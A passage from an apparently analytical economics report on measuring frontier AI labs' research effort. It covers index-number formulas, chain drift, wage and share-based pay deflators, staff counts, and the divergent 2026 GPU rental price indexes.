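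Labs may also change how they combine people and machines between the two years. *The Economic Theory of Index Numbers* (Caves, Christensen and Diewert, 1982) extends the case for the Törnqvist index to this situation and to any returns to scale. It defines two measures of input growth, one using the first year's production methods and one using the second year's. With translog functions, the Törnqvist input index equals the mean of the two. An analyst can therefore still interpret the index after a lab reorganises its work around coding agents, although it no longer describes one fixed way of doing research.

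According to an IMF chapter on the economic theory of price indexes, the choice between superlative formulas generally matters little because they closely approximate each other when prices and quantities are similar in the two periods. A sixfold rise in compute is too large for that condition to hold, and the formulas agree less closely over several years.

### Chaining over several years

Suppose the lab keeps growing at the same rate for three years. Each year, the number of researchers doubles, compute grows sixfold, pay rises by 20 percent and the price of compute halves. An analyst can compare the start of the period directly with the end, or use a chained index, which multiplies together comparisons over shorter periods, called links.

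| | Direct comparison over three years | Three annual links |
|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | 112.0 | 75.0 |
| Törnqvist | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| Fisher | 49.7 | 53.6 |
| Paasche | 22.0 | 38.3 |

In the direct comparison, the Laspeyres index is five times the Paasche index, and even the two superlative indexes differ by 9 percent. Annual links reduce the 9 percent difference to less than 2 percent. The Divisia index for this path is 54.5.

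Shorter links bring the formulas' results closer together because prices and shares change less within each link. If the first year's growth is perfectly smooth, monthly chaining gives 3.61 for the Laspeyres index and 3.54 for the Paasche index, compared with 4.00 and 3.18 for a single annual link. With enough links on a smooth path, all four formulas would give effectively the same result.

### Computers in the US national accounts

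The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles US gross domestic product (GDP), faced the same problem when computers became cheap. Until 1996, its main measure of real growth was a Laspeyres-type index, which valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year. The agency moved the base year forward about every five years.

*Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* (Issues in Science and Technology) reports that the price of US computer investment fell by more than 17 percent a year from 1975 to 1996. Steindel reports that prices in the wider category of office, computing and accounting machinery fell by an average of 11.0 percent a year between 1985 and 1995, while real spending rose by 20.9 percent a year. Valuing this fast-growing category at old prices gave it too much weight. Moving the base year from 1982 to 1987 lowered measured GDP growth for 1982–88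 by 0.3 percentage points a year.

Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, a Federal Reserve paper on the national accounts, shows how bad the problem could get. It calculates US growth in a single year, 1998, using the prices of four different base years:

| Base year for prices | Growth of real GDP in 1998 |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
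| 1970 | 37.4% |

The economy produced the same goods in every row. At 1970 prices, the computers bought in 1998 would have been worth an enormous amount, but people bought that many only because prices had fallen. The table also shows that updating the base every five years would have led to predictable revisions. The growth rate first published at 1990 prices would later have fallen by two percentage points.

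In 1996 the BEA switched to a chained Fisher index with annual links. Jack Triplett, in a note published with Landefeld and Parker's *Preview of the Comprehensive Revision of the National Income and Product Accounts*, explained the change using the example of an economy that produces only apples and oranges. Output grows by 20 percent at the first year's prices and by 6 percent at the second year's. Both sets of prices are equally valid, so the agency takes the geometric mean of the two growth factors, which gives growth of 13 percent. In their later article, Landefeld and Parker consider the simpler option of chaining Laspeyres indexes but reject it because the result is still biased when prices move sharply, as they did in the energy crisis of the 1970s.

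The problem is worse for an AI lab. Computer prices fell 11 to 17 percent a year, so they took roughly four to six years to halve, whereas the invented lab's compute price halves in one. The sector that made computers was also less than 3 percent of the private economy in the 1980s, while compute is half of the lab's spending. An outdated base year took several years to seriously distort the national accounts, but for the lab, using last year's prices already overstates growth by 12 percent.

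One drawback of the switch, which would also apply to research effort, is that the parts of a chained total don't add up to the total. Whelan finds that in 1998 the 24 components of real equipment investment summed to 15 percent more than the official total, and people who ignored this made serious mistakes. For example, subtracting real computer output from real GDP gave growth of 2.1 percent a year for the rest of the economy in 1996–98, when the correct figure was 3.2 percent.

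It therefore makes little sense to ask what share of a lab's real effort is compute. Whelan recommends using shares of actual spending to describe how resources are divided, and contributions to growth to describe where an increase came from. For the invented lab, compute is 56 percent of spending in year 2 and contributes 0.95 of the 1.27 log growth in the Törnqvist index, or 74 percent.

### When chained indexes drift

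Chaining is less reliable when prices and quantities go up and down. Suppose that in year 3 the invented lab returns to 100 researchers, 100 units of compute and the original prices. Comparing years 1 and 3 directly gives a growth factor of 1 under every formula.

A chained Laspeyres index shows effort rising by 26 percent even though the lab has the same inputs as before. Its second link uses year 2 prices, at which the value of the lab's purchases falls from 540 to 170, a factor of 0.315. Multiplying by the first link gives 4.00 × 0.315 = 1.26. This error, called chain drift, would double measured effort after three such cycles. A chained Paasche index has the opposite error and ends at 0.79.

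The Fisher and Törnqvist indexes end at 1, because swapping the start and end of a link turns either index into its reciprocal. But this protects them only if the lab returns by the way it came. Suppose instead that the lab changes its quantities before prices move, both on the way up and on the way down:

1. The lab expands to 200 researchers and 600 units of compute at the original prices.
2. Pay rises to 1.2 and the price of compute falls to 0.5.
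3. The lab shrinks to its original size at these new prices.
4. Prices return to their original level.

A Fisher index chained at every step is multiplied by 4.00 in the expansion and by 0.315 in the contraction, and doesn't change in the other two steps. It therefore ends at 1.26, the same value as the earlier chained Laspeyres index. The Törnqvist index ends at 1.25. Shorter links don't help, because the problem is the order of events, and even the Divisia index ends at 1.26.

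Hulten (1973), in *Divisia index numbers*, worked out when the order doesn't matter, a property called path independence. Similarly, a walker on a hill who adds up the rises and falls between two points gets the same total by any route, because each point has a definite height. In a Divisia index of effort, prices correspond to the slopes. The total is the same by any route if three conditions hold. Some function must give a definite amount of effort for each combination of inputs, relative prices must always match the inputs' relative marginal products in that function, and the function must be homothetic, meaning the cheapest mix of inputs depends only on relative prices and not on the size of the lab. Constant returns to scale are a special case of homotheticity.

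The four-step example breaks these conditions. When pay and the price of compute are both 1.0, the lab uses one unit of compute per researcher before expanding and three afterwards. A lab that always bought the cheapest mix for an unchanging, homothetic way of doing research would use the same ratio both times. Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, explains that when these conditions fail, an economy that leaves a point by one path and returns by another can in principle repeat the loop indefinitely, so the index can reach any value.

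The order of price and quantity changes can affect a chained index even if the lab doesn't return to its starting point. Suppose the lab makes the original one-year changes but buys all its extra compute before prices move and hires all its extra researchers afterwards. A chained Fisher index then gives growth of 4.50. If the lab instead hires before prices move and buys compute afterwards, the index gives 2.79. Both results are outside the range from 3.18 to 4.00 that a cost-minimising lab with unchanged methods must stay within. Balk (2005), in *Divisia price and quantity indices*, finds that every ordinary two-year formula also equals a Divisia-type index along some path of price and quantity changes. Here, changing all the quantities before the prices gives the Laspeyres figure of 4.00, and changing the prices first gives the Paasche figure of 3.18.

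Labs may violate Hulten's conditions for several reasons. A lab that contracts for chips a year ahead won't adjust its purchases whenever the market price changes. Better coding agents may also raise the value of compute relative to researchers, and Hulten notes that technical change that favours one input generally causes path dependence.

According to Hulten's *Growth Accounting* (2009), combining different kinds of staff into a single quantity also requires that the rate at which one kind of worker can replace another not depend on the amount of capital. Hulten calls this condition very restrictive. A lab would violate this condition if more compute made senior researchers more useful relative to junior engineers.

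Drift is a practical problem for official statisticians too. Diewert (2025), in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction*, lists it as one of the two main problems with using scanner data, the detailed sales records from shops. When a product goes on sale, shoppers stock up, and when the price returns to normal, they buy less than usual until their stocks run out. Because the quantity doesn't return to normal as soon as the price does, a weekly chained index can drift even with a superlative formula. A lab that rents a large cluster during a brief price cut and then runs fewer experiments for a while would cause the same drift.

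Diewert's remedy is a multilateral index, which uses data from many periods at once. In one version, designed for comparing countries, the analyst compares each period with the average of all the periods. Two periods with the same prices and quantities then always get the same value, so the index can't drift. This method, applied to the lab's four distinct positions in the loop, puts effort after the expansion and price change at 3.57 times its original level. But each new period changes the average and so revises the earlier figures.

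A simple check for a lab is to calculate a superlative index both directly from the start to the end of the year and as a chain of monthly or quarterly links. If the two results agree, the order in which prices and purchases changed doesn't matter much. If they differ, long links are safer when prices and purchases have fluctuated, and short links are better when they have followed a steady trend. No link length fully solves the problem of an input that starts near zero, because its growth factor is enormous.

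### How much depends on the formula

The effect on the return to research shows which differences matter. If algorithmic efficiency triples in the year when the lab's spending grows 2.70-fold, the results are:

| Measure of effort | Growth factor | Log growth | Return to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending divided by the compute price | 5.40 | 1.69 | 0.65 |
| Laspeyres | 4.00 | 1.39 | 0.79 |
| Törnqvist | 3.57 | 1.27 | 0.86 |
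| Fisher | 3.56 | 1.27 | 0.86 |
| Paasche | 3.18 | 1.16 | 0.95 |
| Spending without adjustment | 2.70 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| Spending divided by pay | 2.25 | 0.81 | 1.35 |

Using only the first or last year's prices can move the return by 0.16, while choosing between Fisher and Törnqvist moves it by about 0.001. Even in the three-year example, where the two formulas can diverge more, the returns differ by only about 0.003 with annual links. For steady trends, the choice between Fisher and Törnqvist therefore barely affects the return. When purchases and prices move at different times, the linking period can matter far more than that choice, as the range from 2.79 to 4.50 shows.

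The price data also matter much more than the choice between superlative formulas. Suppose the lab still spends 300 on compute in year 2, but we use a different source, in which the price fell to 0.7 instead of 0.5. The lab then bought 429 units instead of 600, its effort grew 2.99-fold according to the Törnqvist index, and the return rises from 0.86 to 1.00. In logs, this change in measured effort is about 90 times the difference between the Fisher and Törnqvist indexes.

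## Researchers, their pay and the deflators built on wages

An analyst needs to know how many researchers a lab has and what each one costs, but the data on both are poor. Public staff counts mix researchers with salespeople, and labs pay partly in shares, whose value can triple even if the researchers do no more work.

### Counting researchers

Headcount gives everyone on the payroll equal weight. Statistical agencies usually prefer full-time equivalents, which count each person by the fraction of a normal working year they spend on research. Ten engineers who each spend 40 percent of their time on research count as four full-time equivalents. This corrects for divided time but not for long hours, since nobody counts as more than one. If a team goes from 40 hours a week to 60, its research hours rise by half but its full-time equivalents stay the same.

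Outsiders mostly have to rely on headcount. Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a database that draws on company statements and media reports, is meant to count full-time, permanent staff, which excludes part-time data contractors. It covers only the main AI division at Google but the whole company at OpenAI, including support staff whose counterparts at Google may belong to another division. Companies also outsource different amounts of work. These differences make headcount levels hard to compare across companies, but growth rates are still informative if each company's definition stays the same.

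Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI's estimate that total staff grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Headcounts from scattered reports imply similar rates over a slightly longer period. According to The Information, Anthropic had 300 employees in late 2023 and OpenAI had 770. *OpenAI Plans to Nearly Double Staff to 8,000* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, puts OpenAI at about 4,500 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) puts Anthropic at 5,300 on 30 September, based on the company's registration filing.

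| | Late 2023 | 2026 | Rough growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 770 | 4,500 (March) | 2.1-fold |
| Anthropic | 300 | 5,300 (September) | 2.8-fold |

The dates of staff counts are a weak point. In its work on revenue per employee, Epoch AI warns that a count in the news may be months old. If a lab triples its staff every year, a count that is three months out of date is 24 percent too low. The date also matters when interpreting OpenAI's plan to reach 8,000 people by the end of 2026. If the company had 4,500 people in January, the plan means 1.8-fold growth in a year, but if it had 4,500 in late March, the annual rate is about 2.1-fold.

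A bigger worry is that many of the new employees aren't researchers. Epoch AI analyzed job postings and found that sales and related work had become the top hiring category at both companies. Postings list vacancies, not current staff, so we can't use them to count either company's researchers, but they suggest that total staff is growing faster than research staff.

Suppose a lab grows from 1,000 employees to 3,000 while its research staff grows from 500 to 1,000. Measuring effort by total staff alone gives log growth of 1.10, while the log growth in researchers is only 0.69. The same mistake matters less in a share-weighted index, where it overstates the growth of effort by 0.20 if pay is half of research spending and by 0.06 if pay is 15 percent.

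### Whose researchers count

Even a perfect count of a lab's researchers might cover the wrong group of people. Erdil and colleagues give the example of chess programs. Progress in the best programs could depend on the few people who work on them, or on everyone who studies game-playing software. In a new field, the narrow group usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing.

In the computer chip study by Bloom and colleagues, research effort rose 18-fold across the industry between 1971 and 2014, but 347-fold at Intel alone. Intel accounted for 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971, and its early chips relied heavily on work that other firms had funded.

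Anthropic, which had 85 employees at the start of 2023, is in a similar position. An index of its research input should count its own staff. But if ideas from Google, OpenAI and universities also improved its algorithms, dividing that improvement by the growth of Anthropic's effort alone understates the return to research, because the whole field's effort probably grew more slowly than that of one young company.

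Checking which measure of inputs best predicts progress often doesn't settle such questions. Erdil and colleagues propose that a measure should, at minimum, predict progress significantly better than the assumption that inputs make no difference, and they report that often no available measure does. The choice of measure then has to rest on what is known about how the research works.

### Adjusting for skill

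A lab that doubles its staff by hiring less experienced people hasn't doubled its research labour. The usual correction is to weight people by pay, on the assumption that a lab pays more to those who contribute more.

A wage deflator has to follow the pay of the same kind of researcher over time. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers at $1 million each and adds 100 juniors at $0.5 million each. Its pay bill rises from $100 million to $150 million. If the pay for each kind of job hasn't changed, the lab has 1.5 times as much labour as before. But average pay has fallen to 0.75 times its old level, so deflating by average pay would give 1.5 / 0.75 = 2, which is just the growth in headcount. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask labs to publish staff data by seniority, with researchers and engineers separate.

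Pay is an imperfect guide to skill. Erdil and colleagues mention the objection that dividing spending by wages can fail when the latest researcher to join is less productive than the average one. Pay also depends on when someone was granted shares. If two equally good engineers joined a lab three years apart, the one who joined first may now receive several times as much only because the shares have risen. To weight people by skill, an analyst should use the pay the lab would offer today for each job and level.

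Coding agents also make each researcher more productive, but that gain shouldn't count as skill. The index already includes research inference as a separate input, so treating a researcher with an agent as two researchers would count the agent twice.

### The price of a researcher who is paid in shares

Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, puts Anthropic's staff costs at $107,000 per worker a month, or about $1.28 million a year. Staff cost more at OpenAI's British arm, where Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports total costs of £258 million for an average of 110 people, mostly in salaries and share awards.

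Both averages include other staff, so neither is the price of a researcher. Anthropic's figure is also probably too low. The quarterly bill and the monthly cost per worker imply about 5,300 workers, which matches the count at the end of September, but a fast-growing company has fewer workers on average during a quarter than at its end. If the costs are for the September quarter and staff was growing 2.8-fold a year, the cost per person was about 13 percent higher, or close to $1.5 million a year.

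Valuing the shares is harder. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers and pays each of them $0.5 million a year in cash. When a share was worth $100, the lab also promised each of them 5,000 shares a year, so each researcher costs $1 million a year. The lab spends another $100 million on compute. A year later the share price is $300 and nothing else has changed, so the same people work the same hours with the same chips.

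If the analyst values the shares at the price on the day of the promise, the grant date, pay is still $1 million. At the price on the day the researcher receives them, pay has doubled to $2 million. Measured effort then depends on which value goes into the budget and which goes into the deflator:

| Value of shares in the budget | Value of shares in the deflator | Growth of spending | Growth of deflator | Measured effort |
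|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant date | Grant date | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Day received | Day received | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Day received | Grant date | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Grant date | Day received | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The true answer is 1.00, because only the share price rose that year. An analyst who mixes the two values can find that effort rose by half or fell by 29 percent. This is easy to do by accident, for instance by taking the budget from company accounts and the pay from a website where employees report their current earnings.

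Using the later value in both places gets the growth right in this example but distorts the weights. Researchers appear to make up 67 percent of spending instead of 50 percent. If the lab then tripled its compute and kept the same staff, an index with those weights would show effort growing 1.44-fold, while one with equal weights would show 1.73-fold growth.

The grant-date value is the better measure because it is what the lab gave up when it promised the share to the researcher. The lab could instead have sold the share to an investor for $100 and rented chips with the money. The later gain is a return on holding the share and doesn't measure how much the lab expected the researcher to contribute. Company accounts normally use the grant-date value too, but they spread it over the years before the employee fully owns the shares, so they lag behind the offers a lab is making now.

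Grant values can also rise. If the lab in the example offers the next recruit $0.5 million of shares at the new price, or 1,667 shares, the price of a researcher is unchanged. If it still has to offer 5,000 shares, the price really has doubled.

Competition for researchers has pushed some offers very high. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A deflator should remove all of such an increase, which it can do only if it includes the people whose pay rose. If a lab with 1,000 researchers at $1 million each raises the pay of ten of them to $50 million to stop them leaving, its pay bill rises by 49 percent. If ordinary engineers' pay hasn't changed, using it to deflate the bill would make it look as if the lab had 49 percent more researchers.

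A researcher who leaves a lab usually gives up shares they don't yet fully own, and the new employer may have to replace those shares. A rise in Anthropic's value could therefore also raise what OpenAI must pay to hire from Anthropic, even if Anthropic's own offers stay the same.

### Why Bloom and colleagues divide by wages

Most measures of research effort before AI avoided these problems by using a broad wage series. Bloom and colleagues, for example, divide spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree and call the result the effective number of researchers.

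Some economists divide research spending by wages, even for industries that spend heavily on equipment, because they want to test whether a constant number of researchers can keep an economy growing at a constant rate. In a growing economy, wages tend to rise in line with output per person. If a country with a stable population always spends the same share of its output on research, its research spending also rises in line with wages, so spending divided by wages stays constant. If the hypothesis is right, growth should then stay constant too. Without the division, research effort would seem to rise merely because the country was getting richer.

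That suits their question, but it mismeasures research input at a lab that buys a lot of compute. If the price of compute halves while the lab's compute budget and wages stay the same, the lab can run twice as many experiments, yet its spending divided by wages doesn't change. Any extra discoveries then look like a higher return to research, just as they do when headcount is the only input.

Average graduate pay may understate how fast the pay of an equally able person has risen, because the average graduate may become less able as more people go to college. If so, using it as the deflator overstates the growth of research effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) test two alternative deflators in *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*. For computer chips, research productivity falls by 6.8 percent a year in the original version, 5.8 percent if wages grow one percentage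 point faster each year, and 5.6 percent with GDP per person as the deflator. Assuming faster wage growth cuts the rise in effort since 1971 from 18-fold to about 12-fold, but productivity still falls steeply.

The appendix also compares wage-deflated research spending for the whole US economy with a count of full-time-equivalent researchers, and the two series are very similar. This is good evidence that dividing by wages works for research in general over decades, but weaker evidence for using graduate pay at a frontier lab, whose researchers are in a separate labor market. If their pay doubled in a year when graduate pay rose by 4 percent, deflating by graduate pay would overstate growth in the lab's research staff by a factor of 1.92.

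### Official and earlier deflators

Government statisticians need a price for research because they count it as investment. Firms rarely sell their research, so it usually has no market price. In the BEA working paper *Industry-level Output Price Indexes for R&D*, Robbins, Belay and colleagues (2012) start from the cost of research inputs in each industry and then adjust for the innovators' productivity.

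Adjusting for productivity turns an index of input prices into an index of the price of research output. If input costs rise by 4 percent and statisticians assume that researchers became 1.5 percent more productive, the price of research output rises by only 2.5 percent. If spending rises by 10 percent, real research grows by about 7.5 percent with the adjustment and 6 percent without it. The larger number may be right for GDP, which measures output. But the return to research divides discoveries by inputs, so using the larger number there would wrongly count assumed discoveries as inputs.

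Other deflators track input prices more closely. The Biomedical Research and Development Price Index, calculated by the BEA for the US National Institutes of Health, follows the cost of the staff, supplies and equipment that the institutes fund, with pay as the largest part. In the early 1980s, Edwin Mansfield and colleagues built fixed-weight price indexes for company research by asking firms what their inputs cost. Another index from that period, used by the economist Zvi Griliches, weights hourly pay at 49 percent and the general price of corporate output at 51 percent. The OECD's *Frascati Manual*, the international handbook for research statistics, has long accepted the GDP price index as an approximation where no research price index exists.

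These weights made sense for laboratories where salaries were the main expense and equipment prices moved roughly with other prices. Frontier AI labs spend differently. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A quarterly staff bill of $1.7 billion is about 15 percent of the two combined.

Pay's share of research spending alone could be quite different, because much of the compute serves customers and some of the staff work in sales. If research accounted for 60 percent of compute spending and half of staff costs, pay would be 12 percent of research spending. If it accounted for 20 percent of compute spending and 70 percent of staff costs, pay would be 37 percent. Cunningham and colleagues cite an older estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models.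 Compute is the larger part in all of these cases.

The table below shows one year at a lab that spends 15 percent of its research budget on people and 85 percent on compute. Over the year, its spending on each triples, pay rises by 20 percent, the price of compute falls by 30 percent, and prices in general rise by 3 percent. The last column assumes that algorithmic efficiency also triples.

| Deflator | Weights | Growth of deflator | Growth of effort | Return to research |
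|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 100% pay | 1.20 | 2.50 | 1.20 |
| Griliches's index | 49% pay, 51% general prices | 1.11 | 2.70 | 1.11 |
| GDP price index | 100% general prices | 1.03 | 2.91 | 1.03 |
| The lab's own shares | 15% pay, 85% compute | 0.76 | 3.95 | 0.80 |

The estimated return is above 1 with all three conventional deflators, but well below 1 with the deflator that matches the lab's spending. The conventional deflators all omit the price of compute, so giving wages less weight reduces the error only slightly.

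A wage deflator can also overstate the growth in effort. If the price of compute had risen by 30 percent, the lab's own deflator would have risen to 1.28 and its effort would have grown 2.34-fold, but dividing by wages would still give 2.50. For a compute-heavy lab, the size of the error depends mostly on the price of compute, which a wage deflator leaves out.

### When extra money buys less labour

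Some forecasters skip the deflator and convert money into labour with a fixed elasticity. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, sets this elasticity at 0.35, so 10 percent more money buys about 3.4 percent more labour, and twice the money buys only 27 percent more.

If doubling the money buys 27 percent more labour, each unit of labour costs 57 percent more. This could happen because the same people are paid more or because labs have to hire less productive people. The 0.35 therefore reflects how scarce researchers are. It is not labour's share of spending or a measure of how many discoveries the extra labour would produce.

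An elasticity this low is more plausible for a whole economy than for one lab. *GATE* models a single planner who invests on behalf of everyone and has no competitors to recruit from, whereas a lab can hire from rivals, universities and other industries. Anthropic's staff has been growing roughly 2.8-fold a year. To grow that fast with an elasticity of 0.35, a lab would have to raise its pay bill 19-fold every year, and pay per person would rise almost sevenfold. If that had been happening, Anthropic's cost per worker a year earlier would have been under $200,000, which is hard to believe.

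Dividing a lab's pay bill by the pay of comparable researchers already removes the rise in the price of research labor, so applying the elasticity as well would remove it twice. The elasticity is more useful for forecasts, where future pay is unknown.

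## What happened to the price of compute

The cost of a calculation fell for decades, but in 2026 the cost of renting existing AI chips rose sharply. Published rental indexes differ on how much it rose and, for one month, on whether it rose at all.

### A chip, an hour and a calculation

The price of compute can mean the purchase price of a chip, the hourly price of renting one, or the cost of a given number of calculations. Most of the public data cover Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs). The relevant models, from oldest to newest, are the H100, H200, B200 and B300.

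Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* gives dealers' median asking prices for eight-chip servers. These work out to $40,555 per chip for new H100s, $30,750 for refurbished H100s and $68,035 for new B300s. According to Nvidia's specifications, a B300 does about 2.3 times as many 16-bit calculations per second as an H100. The same amount of 16-bit computing power therefore costs about 26 percent less with B300s than with new H100s, but only about 3 percent less than with refurbished H100s.

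Chip prices and hourly rents don't have to move together. A buyer gets all the hours the chip has left, so the purchase price depends on the rents people expect in future years as well as today's rent.

### The long decline

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) uses the rough rule that a dollar buys twice as much computing speed every two years. Under this rule, the price of computing speed falls by 29 percent a year, or 0.35 in logs.

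Douglas and Verstyuk measure computing capital in physical units, calculations per second. Each year they multiply US investment in computers by the computing speed a dollar bought that year, then add the result to what remains of earlier purchases after depreciation. Spending grew much more slowly than the stock, so almost all of the stock's enormous growth came from falling prices. They consider physical units easier to defend than the usual practice of adding up different kinds of capital in money terms.

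Their series covers all computing, and they assume that AI research uses a constant share of it. They doubt this assumption because Nvidia's revenue rose from 3 percent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022. If AI's share of computing rose at the same rate, compute for AI grew faster than their series, by about 0.15 a year in logs.

Earlier studies of research also give compute a weight of only 0.20, based on how much research organisations spend on payroll. With that weight, overstating the price of compute by 10 percent lowers measured research input by about 2 percent. For a lab that spends 85 percent of its research budget on compute, the same error lowers measured effort by about 8 percent, so measuring labs' effort requires much better price data than those studies needed.

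Rents for AI chips fell too, at first. SemiAnalysis, a chip and data-centre research firm, publishes an H100 index that combines rates from many providers. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the index at $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 and $2.81 in December 2025, a fall of 58 percent. The middle of the firm's range for one-year contracts fell 42 percent over the same period, from about $2.98 to $1.73. Contract customers were already paying less because they had committed in advance, so they had less to gain when market rents fell.

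### The reversal in 2026

Reports in 2026 put the rise in rents since January at about 160 percent for the H200, 120 percent for the B200 and 35 percent for the H100. The H100 figure matches the 35 percent rise in the midpoint of SemiAnalysis' one-year contract range between January and April. The increases for the other two chips depend heavily on the choice of index and dates.

*The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although most people in the industry had expected rents to drop as newer chips arrived. Demand from coding agents and from image and video generation surged. Supply also suffered as memory prices rose several-fold in a year, server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of parts, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters.

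By March it was almost impossible to rent an H100, H200 or B200 for any length of time, and customers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September. SemiAnalysis helps arrange rentals and sells pricing data, so it has a financial interest in the market but also direct knowledge of deals that outsiders don't see.

Rents were still rising in late summer on Ornn, a platform for trading compute. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reports that Ornn's H100 price reached $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up 22 percent in a month. The H200 cost $4.56 an hour and the B200 $6.75. Companies apparently turned to the H100, which was released in 2022, because they couldn't get enough of the newest chips. The H100 price rose unevenly, moving between the mid-$2 range and above $3 within those 30 days.

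The shortage may have eased since then. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, from late November, describes a sudden oversupply. A price index for research effort in 2026 therefore has to track a rise and possibly a fall within one year. When prices move like this, the timing of purchases starts to matter and chained indexes can drift.

### Why the rental indexes disagree

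Estimates of the B200's hourly price in spring 2026 differ widely. Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology markets, reports that Ornn's price rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 about six weeks later. *Decomposing the B200 curve* (2026), by GPU Markets, a small project that tracks advertised rates, shows a fall from about $6.66 to $5.88 between mid-March and mid-April. SemiAnalysis' composite index gives a third figure.

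| Source | What it measures | B200 rent per hour, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | Weighted mean of rates across many providers | $3.68 |
| Ornn | Completed short-term rentals | $4.95 |
| GPU Markets | Median advertised rate | $5.88 |

The highest figure is 60 percent above the lowest. The changes differ even more, because the Ornn price more than doubled while advertised rates fell by 12 percent.

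Advertised and transacted prices can move in opposite directions because customers don't always pay the advertised rate. When chips are plentiful, a provider may keep its list price and offer discounts. In a shortage the discounts disappear, so the average price paid rises even if no list price changes. The advertised B200 rate was almost three times the Ornn price in March but only about a fifth higher in April, which fits this explanation.

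Advertised rates also become less informative when no chips are left to rent. SemiAnalysis explains that providers of on-demand chips, which customers can rent by the hour without a commitment, usually fix a price and change it only occasionally. Changes in demand therefore affect the share of chips in use before they affect the price. Once every chip is in use, nobody else can rent one at the listed price. According to GPU Markets' *Methodology*, its data also leave out negotiated contracts, private agreements and auctions.

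Price indexes also disagree because they cover different types of contract. SemiAnalysis reports that most rental business is done under privately negotiated contracts of six months or more. It surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month about the prices of these contracts and reports the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Ornn's index instead tracks spot prices, using only completed transactions (Chowdhry, 2026, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*).

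In commodity markets, "spot" means a sale for immediate delivery, but cloud companies also use it for spare capacity that they can take back at short notice. This capacity is usually cheap because a customer can lose the chip in the middle of a job. During the shortage it was no longer reliably cheap, and SemiAnalysis found customers competing to pay $14 an hour for B200 spot capacity at Amazon.

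Two indexes of transactions can also differ. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) describes an index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds, the cloud companies that specialise in AI chips. The index was $2.74 on 16 October, up 4.6 percent in 30 days, which implies about $2.62 in mid-September. Ornn's H100 price had been $3.28 nine days earlier. Part of the gap could be a real fall, since the Ornn price is volatile, but the two indexes also draw on different rentals and treat them differently. The neocloud index gives larger rentals more weight and adjusts extreme prices. EconoTimes also gives a median advertised rate of $3.53 for October, 29 percent above the neocloud index, but warns that the samples and dates differ too much for a direct comparison.

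Silicon Data, another price provider, reported a much smaller increase than Ornn. Silicon Data's chief executive, Carmen Li, said in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that on-demand rents at neoclouds had risen 15 to 20 percent since January for the H100, the B200 and the older A100. On-demand prices adjust slowly, so this figure can be accurate for on-demand rentals even if prices rose much more in another part of the market.

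Safeguards against bad data can also hide real price changes. SemiAnalysis' composite index excludes any input that jumps implausibly far in one step, temporarily fills gaps with a provider's last accepted price, and gives more weight to hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies. These rules prevent one faulty feed from moving the index, but they also make it slow to reflect a shortage if hyperscalers take a long time to change their listed prices. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the composite fell from $2.84 to $2.80, while the same firm's one-year contract price for the same chip rose by 38 percent.

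The choice between those two series has a large effect on measured effort. In the earlier example, a lab with 85 percent of its research spending on compute triples its spending on both people and compute and raises pay by 20 percent. Its effort grows 2.95-fold if the price of compute follows the composite, but 2.22-fold if it follows one-year contracts. If algorithmic efficiency triples over the same period, the return to research is 1.01 using the composite and 1.38 using one-year contracts.

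Price agencies are trying to make the market easier to measure. Platts, S&P Global's commodity price service, began publishing 16 daily assessments of compute prices on 1 December (吳, 2026, *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*). They cover on-demand and interruptible rental of four Nvidia chips and give each price per chip-hour and per million output tokens (the pieces of text a model produces). Separating the two kinds of rental should remove one source of confusion, but the assessments don't cover multi-year contracts.

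When CF Benchmarks (2026) introduced its own H100 index in July, it wrote that no single transparent reference price for compute was widely established. The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October* notes that two companies can pay very different rates for identical capacity without knowing it. Even an accurate market average could therefore misstate the price a particular lab pays.

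### Newer chips and the cost of a calculation

Whether newer chips made up for higher rents in 2026 depends on what kind of calculation the lab needs.

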